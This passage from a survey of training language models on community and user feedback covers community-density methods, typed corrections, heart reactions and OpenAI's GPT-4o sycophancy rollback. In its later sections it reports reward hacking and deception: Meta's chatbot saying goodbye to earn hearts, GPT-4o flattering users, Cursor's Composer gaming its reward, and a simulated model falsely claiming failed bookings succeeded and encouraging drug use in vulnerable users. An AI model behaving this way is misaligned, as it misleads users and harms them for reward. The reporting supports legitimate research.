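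To check the AI judges, three experts per community assessed 200 examples in total. The AI verdict matched the expert majority 78% of the time. Agreement among the experts was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts compared a model's reply with a real member's reply, while the table has comparisons between two models' replies. Telling a small model from a person is probably easier than telling two versions of the same small model apart, so the judges may be less reliable on the comparisons in the table.

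Some of DGRO's replies look better than the fine-tuned model's. When someone in an eating-disorder community wrote that they were about to binge, the fine-tuned model repeated that it was sorry they felt this way. DGRO's model acknowledged how hard such moments are, pointed to the progress the person had already made and suggested pausing to breathe.

The method can fail badly when none of the candidates resembles anything the community has accepted. In one thread about buying semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from compounding pharmacies, a member warned that nobody could guarantee its safety. The program had to rank two generated candidates, a confused question about the drug shortage and a definition of the keto diet. It ranked the definition higher, so training would have rewarded changing the subject to a restrictive diet in an eating-disorder community. Discarding pairs in which both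 candidates have very low density would probably prevent many such errors.

### Authentic and harmful

The judges were not asked whether DGRO's replies were good for the person receiving them, and authenticity can be a poor guide to that. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 on tweets from each of six communities concerned with diet and body image, one of which promoted eating disorders. In 248 of 300 comparisons, an expert found that the fine-tuned models' tweets matched the community better than those of a model that only had examples in its prompt.

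Chu and colleagues then gave each model a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen people for eating disorders. The model of the pro-eating-disorder community scored 45.0 for concern about weight and shape, and met all three of the other criteria for high risk. The model of a community that opposes eating disorders scored 13.3 and met none of the three. The first model served the researchers' purpose, because they wanted accurate imitations to help identify communities at risk. That same accuracy would make it dangerous as a chatbot for people with eating disorders.

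They used ordinary fine-tuning, but DGRO has no safeguard that would change the outcome, because a community that praises starvation produces dense clusters of replies praising it. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms and misinformation, and say that any correction must come from outside the method, such as by filtering the data. The same concern applies to the conflict forums. In one example from VK, a real member demanded to know whether sanctions would stop the treatment of sick children and who was responsible for "this madness". A model that learns to sound like this member may also learn the forum's account of who is to blame.

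Even in a well-moderated support community, the typical reply may not be very good. *LLUMI* trained its model on r/SuicideWatch, where members support people in crisis. On a five-point scale, outside raters gave the community's real replies an average of 2.9 for empathy and 3.1 for safety, and gave the model's replies 4.4 and 4.5. If those ratings are right, a method that pulls a model towards the community's typical reply would make the model worse.

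But the raters were not in crisis, and they may have rewarded polish that a suicidal person would find hollow. General standards can misjudge a community badly. In Chu and colleagues' study, an automatic toxicity detector gave its highest scores to tweets from the community that opposes eating disorders, evidently because its members were harsh about diet culture. Yet that community's model had one of the lowest risk scores. A developer who filtered the community's data for toxicity might remove much of what makes it protective.

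### Who speaks for a community

*ComPO* and DGRO treat a community as if it had one set of preferences. *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about what they valued in their subreddits. Members of the same subreddit disagreed 47% more about safety (the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour) than about other values, and safety is where a model's mistakes could do the most harm.

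Moderators wanted their communities to be 57% less democratic than other members did, where "democratic" means that members have a say in moderators' decisions. Since moderators decide which replies stay up, a model trained on the surviving replies will partly learn the moderators' preferences. A developer can't simply use the written rules instead, because *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of 100 subreddits, found a persistent gap between what the rules prescribe and what earns approval.

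People who read without posting have no influence on acceptance density. Suppose a support forum has 1,000 members, of whom 100 post and 900 only read, and that 70 of the posters and 270 of the readers prefer blunt advice. Only 34% of members prefer bluntness, but if each poster writes equally often and in the style they prefer, 70% of the replies will be blunt.

DGRO then exaggerates the majority further. If blunt and gentle replies form equally tight clusters, a typical blunt candidate has 70/30 times the density of a typical gentle one and wins every comparison. DPO therefore receives the same label each time, as if the forum were unanimous. Votes can hide a minority in a similar way, because a preference pair records only which comment won. *ComPO* warns that models tuned this way could reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with the majority. A developer could reduce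 the exaggeration by labelling each pair at random in proportion to the two densities, so that gentle replies win 30% of the time, although this would still not count the readers.

Gerard and Volkova say that DGRO is unsuitable for aligning a whole platform, where it could entrench dominant groups. They would use it only for analysis unless there is community consent, proper governance and some means of redress. They recommend it for stable communities with established norms, enough text and values that fit the model's purpose. They think small, polarised or harmful communities still need explicit human supervision.

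These conditions exclude some of the communities that most need an alternative to paid labels. They also require somebody to decide whether a community's values are fit to learn from. Density cannot be used to decide this, because a forum that encourages starvation can be as stable and consistent as one that supports recovery. For the eating-disorder data, Gerard and Volkova relied on clinicians to help select what the model would learn from. That takes much less expert time than labelling thousands of replies, but it means that outsiders judged the communities before the model learned anything from them.

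## Corrections that users type during a chat

Gerard and Volkova's method uses the replies a community has accepted to infer what it wants, but chatbot users often say outright what they want. One WildChat user asked ChatGPT for a 2,000-word essay on how political ideologies influence modern political thinking. The answer was about 9,500 characters, or roughly 1,500 words, and the user typed "i said 2000 + word".

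A user's complaint that an essay is too short gives a developer more information than a vote would, because it identifies a fault and implies the remedy. To train on it, the developer can have a model rewrite the essay at the requested length, then store the original request and both essays as a preference pair, with the longer essay marked as preferred. The user never sees the longer essay, so the developer is assuming that it would have pleased them.

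Typed feedback is also more common than ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### Kinds of feedback and how often they occur

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) sorted the feedback users type during chats into five kinds. They read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations.

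| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Thanking or praising | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A correction is explicit feedback, whereas a rephrased request is usually implicit, since the user may not mention the answer. These categories can overlap. The essay complaint repeats the request and points out an error, so it could go in the first or third row.

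The researchers then used Mixtral, an open language model, to find the feedback automatically. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 (43%) were correct, and it found 58% of the feedback that was there. Some of its mistakes are debatable. For example, a user who had asked how the chatbot worked then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new question. Across the whole collection, Mixtral extracted about 174,000 examples of feedback, with roughly 15 complaints or clarifications for every expression of thanks.

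Estimates of how common feedback is depend on what researchers count. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 WildChat conversations and found them in about 12.8%. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. They also showed that detection gets harder when a model must label a whole conversation. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Newer models would probably do better, but the early datasets relied on detectors of this kind.

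The first training results showed little benefit from users' praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's in 78% of comparisons. When they trained it on the same number of randomly chosen chat answers, the figure was 75%, so most of the improvement came from seeing examples of chat.

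Shi and colleagues made more use of complaints by having GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a new answer with that summary in its instructions. They paired each new answer with the original and marked the new one as preferred. On AlpacaEval 2, models trained on these pairs beat models trained on AI-labelled UltraFeedback prompts by about 2 points in two model families and lost by about 1 point in a third.

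### Rewriting the answer that drew the complaint

Jin and colleagues developed a more elaborate version of this approach in 2025. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4o identifies messages in which a user retries a request and gives some feedback.
2. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in training, rewrites the earlier answer to take account of the message. Its instructions are to avoid making the answer much longer unless the user asks for that, and to stay within safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.
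3. A language model reads the user's other messages and summarises how they like to be answered in up to five points. The researchers call this summary a persona.
4. A reward model scores both answers, and the program discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower. Further filters remove unclear requests and poor answers.
5. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, with the persona in the prompt.

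The training objective is the same as in *ComPO*, except that a persona replaces the subreddit's name. Training can therefore make the same answer more likely for a user who likes statistics and less likely for one who wants a quick summary.

A second method covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, an existing reward model scores them given the persona, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The user contributes only the persona and doesn't judge any of the answers.

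The data also differs from real use because the researchers kept the users' messages but, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, had Llama write new answers to fit around them. The user who complained about the essay's length never saw Llama's version, which might have been long enough.

For the main test, OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with the answers ChatGPT had originally given to 100 users, taking the users' personas into account. The table also gives results on two general benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

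| Model | Win rate for WildChat users (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites made without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites made with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Trained with a reward model, no persona | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Trained with a reward model and persona | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

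Training on feedback-guided rewrites raised the win rate for WildChat users by 19.5 points, but training on rewrites made without any feedback raised it by 13.8. On the two general benchmarks, the feedback added about 1 point or less. Feedback seems to help mainly by fitting the answer to the person, and its benefit was larger, at 7.6 points, when both models also received the persona while answering. Ten human judges preferred the trained models to the original Llama more than 70% of the time, but the judges were not the users who had made the requests.

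Most of the gains from user-guided rewrites depend on the reward model that filters the pairs. Filtering raised the gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the test with WildChat users and from 3.3 to 17.7 on the general benchmarks. Jin and colleagues attribute the small gains without filtering to low-quality requests, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts what the user asked for earlier. The method therefore still needs a conventional reward model to select which user feedback to use.

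They also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8% for a model trained on simulated chats. In those chats, simulated users commented on 10,000 flawed mathematics solutions with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The simulated users knew where the first mistake was because human annotators had already marked it, whereas a real user who needs help with the problem often wouldn't know. Since the reasoning tests were for this model, they do not show whether training on real chats reduced the other models' reasoning ability. The clearest loss among those other models was in following instructions, where scores fell by 1 to 2 points when the models received a persona while answering.

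### Learning from the next message in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's reply itself as the training signal. A model can often identify what was wrong with its answer once the reply is in its context. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), trains the model to answer as it would if it had been given the reply in advance. It does not use the rewrite, the reward model or the feedback detector.

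In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The program now gives the same model the original question together with the objection, labelled as a future message that should guide its answer. The model does not write anything new. The program only checks how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) of the old answer has become. The advantage of the i-th token is

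Aᵢ = ln [ p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

where x is the conversation up to the answer and o is the user's next message. Suppose the model first gave "YES" a probability of 0.8 and gave the comma after it 0.6, and that with the objection in view these become 0.9 and 0.05. "YES" then has an advantage of 0.12 and the comma has one of −2.5. Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model learns to stop after one word. The essay complaint would presumably penalise the words with which the model began to wrap up too early.

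An irrelevant reply should have little effect. In one test, the user asked for an email and, after receiving it, replied "What is 27*4?" The advantages were close to zero throughout the email. There is therefore less need for a separate detector to identify which replies contain feedback.

They trained four models on 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback collection, which yielded about 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written those answers, so the four models learned from criticism of other models' mistakes. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

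| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | IFEval (%) | Arena-Hard, maths and coding (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

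Only the 8-point gain for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval is large, and that model also got worse at mathematics and coding. Many of the other changes are small enough to be chance, though nearly all are improvements. Ordinary fine-tuning on the old answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so SDPO's gain did not come from imitating those answers. Retraining with the follow-up messages shuffled between conversations would show more directly whether the users' words caused the gain.

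The method also worked on a random sample of WildChat conversations, but less well. Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6 and lost 0.6 on the mathematics and coding prompts.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also justify the method theoretically. They assume that users choose their replies according to a hidden reward r, and that a model that reads a reply updates on it by Bayes' rule. The average advantage of a whole answer is then r − ln Z, where Z is a normalising term, so they interpret the method as implicitly maximising the user's reward. However, Z depends on the answer. If an answer is worth 5 to the user whatever they type next, ln Z is also 5 and the advantage is zero. Under these assumptions, the method learns from an answer only to the extent that the answer changes what the user is likely to say next.

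A more practical danger is that users can be wrong. If a user insists that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the model favors that claim when given the question again with the user's message, training will make the true answer less likely. The researchers acknowledge that SDPO cannot tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell only from 36.6% to 36.5%, so mistaken corrections in this data do not seem to have done much harm.

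Developers have started to train models on users' follow-up messages in live products. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that updates a personal agent from its user's corrections and repeated questions while the agent is in use. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trained its Composer 1.5 model on users' reactions and reported 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and 2.28% more edits that stayed in the user's code. It also warned that reward hacking is an especially serious problem in this kind of training, since a model might reduce complaints by making its faults harder to notice rather than by writing better code.

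### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues doubt that the content of complaints makes a good training signal. They took conversations in which users had complained and asked GPT-4o-mini to answer the original request again, either with or without seeing the complaint. Then they trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers. For comparison, they also used new answers to random requests. The table gives average scores over five runs for the WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

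| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints, complaint unseen | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To requests that drew complaints, complaint seen | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, the one that involved seeing the complaint produced the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. With LMSYS data, the complaints helped one of the two models on MT-Bench but again hurt both on WildBench.

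Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow such requests less closely. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The training data then pairs the original request for pasta with a vegan recipe. A model trained on many such examples will add requirements that users didn't ask for.

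In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that user feedback is a good signal and that AI judges fail to notice the improvement it brings. They took 1,000 pieces of feedback from real chats and had two models revise the criticised answers, both with and without the feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had resolved the user's issue. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

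| Result on real chats | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | Qwen3-8B (small) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge prefers the revision made with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Same, where only that revision resolved the issue | 34% | 54% |

The last row is central to their argument. In 215 cases for the large model, only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue, yet the judge chose the other revision 63% of the time. A judge like this could hide a real gain from a training method based on feedback.

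Their experiment supports them. It used 2,000 answers with planted errors, such as a reversed cause or a missing step. When the judge compared an original answer with its damaged copy, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time, so it could detect these errors when nothing else had changed. But when it compared two full revisions by the large model, only one of which had fixed the error, it chose the corrected one just 55% of the time. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, which the researchers think distracted the judge from the content. In 2024, Shi and colleagues had similarly noticed that GPT-4 often failed to favour answers that fitted a user's wishes until they gave it those wishes as a checklist.

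### What counts as resolved

The results from real chats are weaker evidence than those from planted errors, because nobody established what the right answer was in the real chats. A revision counts as resolved if it does what the user's feedback asked for, so a model that sees the feedback has in effect seen the scoring criterion and should score higher.

The experiment also counts user corrections that are wrong. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, and the user replies that it does. A revision that adopts the user's claim can pass as resolved, while one that keeps the correct answer fails. If the judge then prefers the correct answer, the experiment records this as the judge's mistake. The marking instructions tell the checker to look for newly introduced errors, which should catch some of these cases, but the human annotators said they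 could not guarantee that revisions had introduced none. The researchers call the measure only an approximation on real chats.

Human annotators agreed with the automatic checker much less on real chats than on planted errors. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81 on planted errors and 0.24 on 63 examples from real chats. If about 80% of revisions pass, a kappa of 0.24 means that the checker and the annotators disagree on about 24% of them, as they would if each made random mistakes 14% of the time.

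Errors of that size matter because the researchers selected pairs on which the two verdicts differed. If both revisions are equally good, the checker will still pass the one made with feedback and fail the other 12% of the time (0.14 × 0.86). That would happen in about 120 of 1,000 pairs, so as many as half of the 215 cases might be labelling errors, with no single good answer for the judge to pick.

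The reply also does not fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. They used the same GPT-4 judge and instructions for MT-Bench and WildBench, and the judge found clear gains on MT-Bench. It might have missed improvements only on the harder questions, which would fit the finding that models are worse at judging problems they cannot solve themselves. But Mistral's WildBench score was 20 points lower when the training answers took account of complaints, so the judge would have had to mistake better answers for much worse ones. The reply predicts that its findings will also hold for training, but it did not train any models to test this.

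*WildReward* (2026) provides better evidence that chats contain a usable signal. It trained reward models with 4 or 8 billion parameters directly on real users' reactions. They matched or beat conventional reward models, some of them far larger, and did especially well on a test of whether they score correct answers above incorrect ones. *WildReward* attributes this to users tending to complain about answers that are long and wrong. The result does not depend on whether a revision obeyed the user, although recognising a bad answer is easier than learning from a complaint how to write a better one.

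### Personal and general feedback

Before running their experiment on real chats, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback qualified. A human reviewer checked a sample of these decisions and judged 86% of them correct. The essay complaint would presumably qualify, since anyone who asks for 2,000 words wants about 2,000. The vegan request and most complaints about tone presumably would not.

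The experiment used only general feedback, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on complaints of every kind. This may explain much of the disagreement. Feedback about errors could help train a shared model, even if training on it together with everyone's personal wishes makes that model worse. To test this, researchers could repeat Liu and colleagues' training with only the general feedback and see whether the losses on WildBench disappear.

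Pooling personal feedback also imposes the most common taste on everyone. Jin and colleagues estimated that 49.9% of a sample of 5,000 WildChat users preferred expansive answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones. A shared model trained on all their feedback would probably give more expansive answers, which over a third of users would like less. Shi and colleagues accept this trade-off. They say they want to learn the broad preference of all users, and they built their test from requests where users' wishes were most typical.

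The alternative is to use each person's feedback to adapt the model only for that person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users, one of whom liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge with the same tastes preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. The judge was told to ignore factual accuracy, so these percentages don't measure it. When the user's tastes suddenly reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Real users would be harder to learn from, because they don't comment on style after every answer and their wishes vary from task to task.

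Describing the user's tastes in the prompt worked about as well in several of these tests. A written description is easier for users to inspect and correct than changes to a model's parameters, and deleting it removes its influence completely.

A model trained on one person's feedback could learn preferences that it should not follow. Liu and colleagues found that requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because some users thanked the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Other people's feedback might outweigh this in a shared model, but a personal model has no such feedback, so a person with an eating disorder who repeatedly asks for stricter diets could train it to offer them. Jin and colleagues' instruction to keep rewrites safe offers some protection. SDPO has no such instruction by default, although its developers suggest adding principles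 to the prompt that tells the model how to use the next message.

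## Emoji reactions and thumbs as rewards in deployed chatbots

A typed correction often shows what the user wanted changed. A heart or a thumbs-down shows only whether the user liked an answer, but it is easy to count and needs no second model to interpret it. Meta and OpenAI have used such reactions to train chatbots with very large audiences, and both have described what went wrong.

### Meta's Love reactions

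Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one answer in a thousand gets a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

They chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to come back. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day answers that earned a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. But people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes users stay.

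The training data consisted of a million conversations. The researchers raised the share of hearted answers to 10%, because at the natural rate the data would have included only about a thousand hearted answers. They labelled all the rest 0, so an answer that solved the user's problem but received no heart counted the same as a useless one.

The resulting model scored a random hearted answer above a random unhearted one 85% of the time. It was also good at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten earlier versions, the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts Meta saw when it tested those versions on users. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised a proper refusal, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier barely helped.

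Han and colleagues therefore relied on other rewards to protect safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness and safety rewards, both learned from annotators' preferences, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the hearts reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so when the hearts reward scored an answer to an ordinary user message, the helpfulness reward apparently did not.

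Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 answers | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased by 28% at the highest weight, but that is only 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. Han and colleagues calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, but one user may give many hearts. If this doubled the variance, the 28% increase would still be statistically significant, but the 9.7% increase at the lower weight would not.

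Han and colleagues write in their introduction that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, which is a generous reading of their results. If the helpfulness scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a fall of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. At a weight of 0.1, which Han and colleagues consider a healthy balance, they would prefer it only about 52% of the time.

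### Saying goodbye to earn a heart

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly. The chatbot trained with the higher weight on this reward began to end conversations that users had not finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Even the version trained with the lower weight once answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

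The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. If that held in the live test, the extra goodbyes contributed only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from tone, since the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

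Kyle Corbitt's headline writer, described earlier, failed because its reward model predicted a huge number of upvotes for a false headline. Meta's reward model was much more accurate. The average score it gave rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, and actual hearts rose by 10% and 28%. Meta's problem was that users give hearts for warmth and farewells more than for help, so predicting hearts better would not have solved it.

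Han and colleagues suggest counting the hearts reward only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. This would still allow the chatbot to say goodbye when the user is leaving. But it might also reward a warm, well-organised answer that is false, unless the helpfulness model is good at checking facts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had more serious trouble with a similar reward. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the chatbot told someone who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40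 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a brief account from the week of the rollback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more technical detail.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to all users |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
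| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published the brief account |
| 2 May | Published the detailed account |

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included more recent training data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations.

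### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. It measured their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the chatbot. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

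This was a weak check on the new reward because it relied largely on the same kind of evidence. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should get more of them in a test, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. Meta could make the same mistake with heart reactions. Han and colleagues propose using the predicted number of hearts to block bad releases, but say developers also need separate checks of facts, safety and helpfulness.

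OpenAI says that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI put the good numbers ahead of the testers' doubts, which the company now calls the wrong decision.

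It is harder to explain why users liked the model in the test but complained about it within two days of release. Users may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, and many others may still have liked the model. Ratings from the days of the full release would help settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

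### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI established that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that the combined model was noticeably more sycophantic. It did not show that the new reward caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that all the changes may have contributed in combination. It believed they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' preference for agreeable answers had likely made the shift worse. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

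Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that teams examined the components of the update and found that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The teams may have seen internal comparisons that support this, but neither the newspaper nor the company has published any. The obvious experiment would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward and change nothing else.

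The new reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI had also been training GPT-4o on other user preferences. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers relied heavily on the users' choices. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

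Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths. These cases cannot be attributed to the thumbs reward, because adding it affected all users for only a few days, and the restored earlier version was OpenAI's default model for much of that spring and summer.

### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. It said it would revise how it used feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings.

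The value of this last change depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction. Daily return visits would be a poor measure, since the sycophantic model increased them. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a reason not to treat frequent use as evidence of benefit, even though unhappy people may simply use it more.

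Commercial pressure to please users continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that by December, Altman was calling for "better use of user signals". Futurism interprets this as willingness to accept more sycophancy, but the phrase could equally refer to better filtering or longer-term measures.

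In 2026 Cursor was openly enthusiastic about training its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company can release a new version every five hours. Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written.

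Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because they are trying to get work done and will notice when it goes badly. The argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, because a programmer can test code by running it. Even so, Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward. OpenAI might have caught its problem earlier by measuring flattery separately from users' ratings.

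### Simulated users who can be swayed

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations that training on ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, using a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than comparisons between pairs of answers. Other language models played the users and rated the answers.

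The trained model learned to exploit these users' mistakes. When a travel-booking tool failed, users could not see the failure and rated the model badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

In these tests, every user gave misguided ratings. Williams and colleagues then repeated the drug-use setting, which also covered other harmful habits, with a population in which only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging such habits. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the background information did not mention gullibility.

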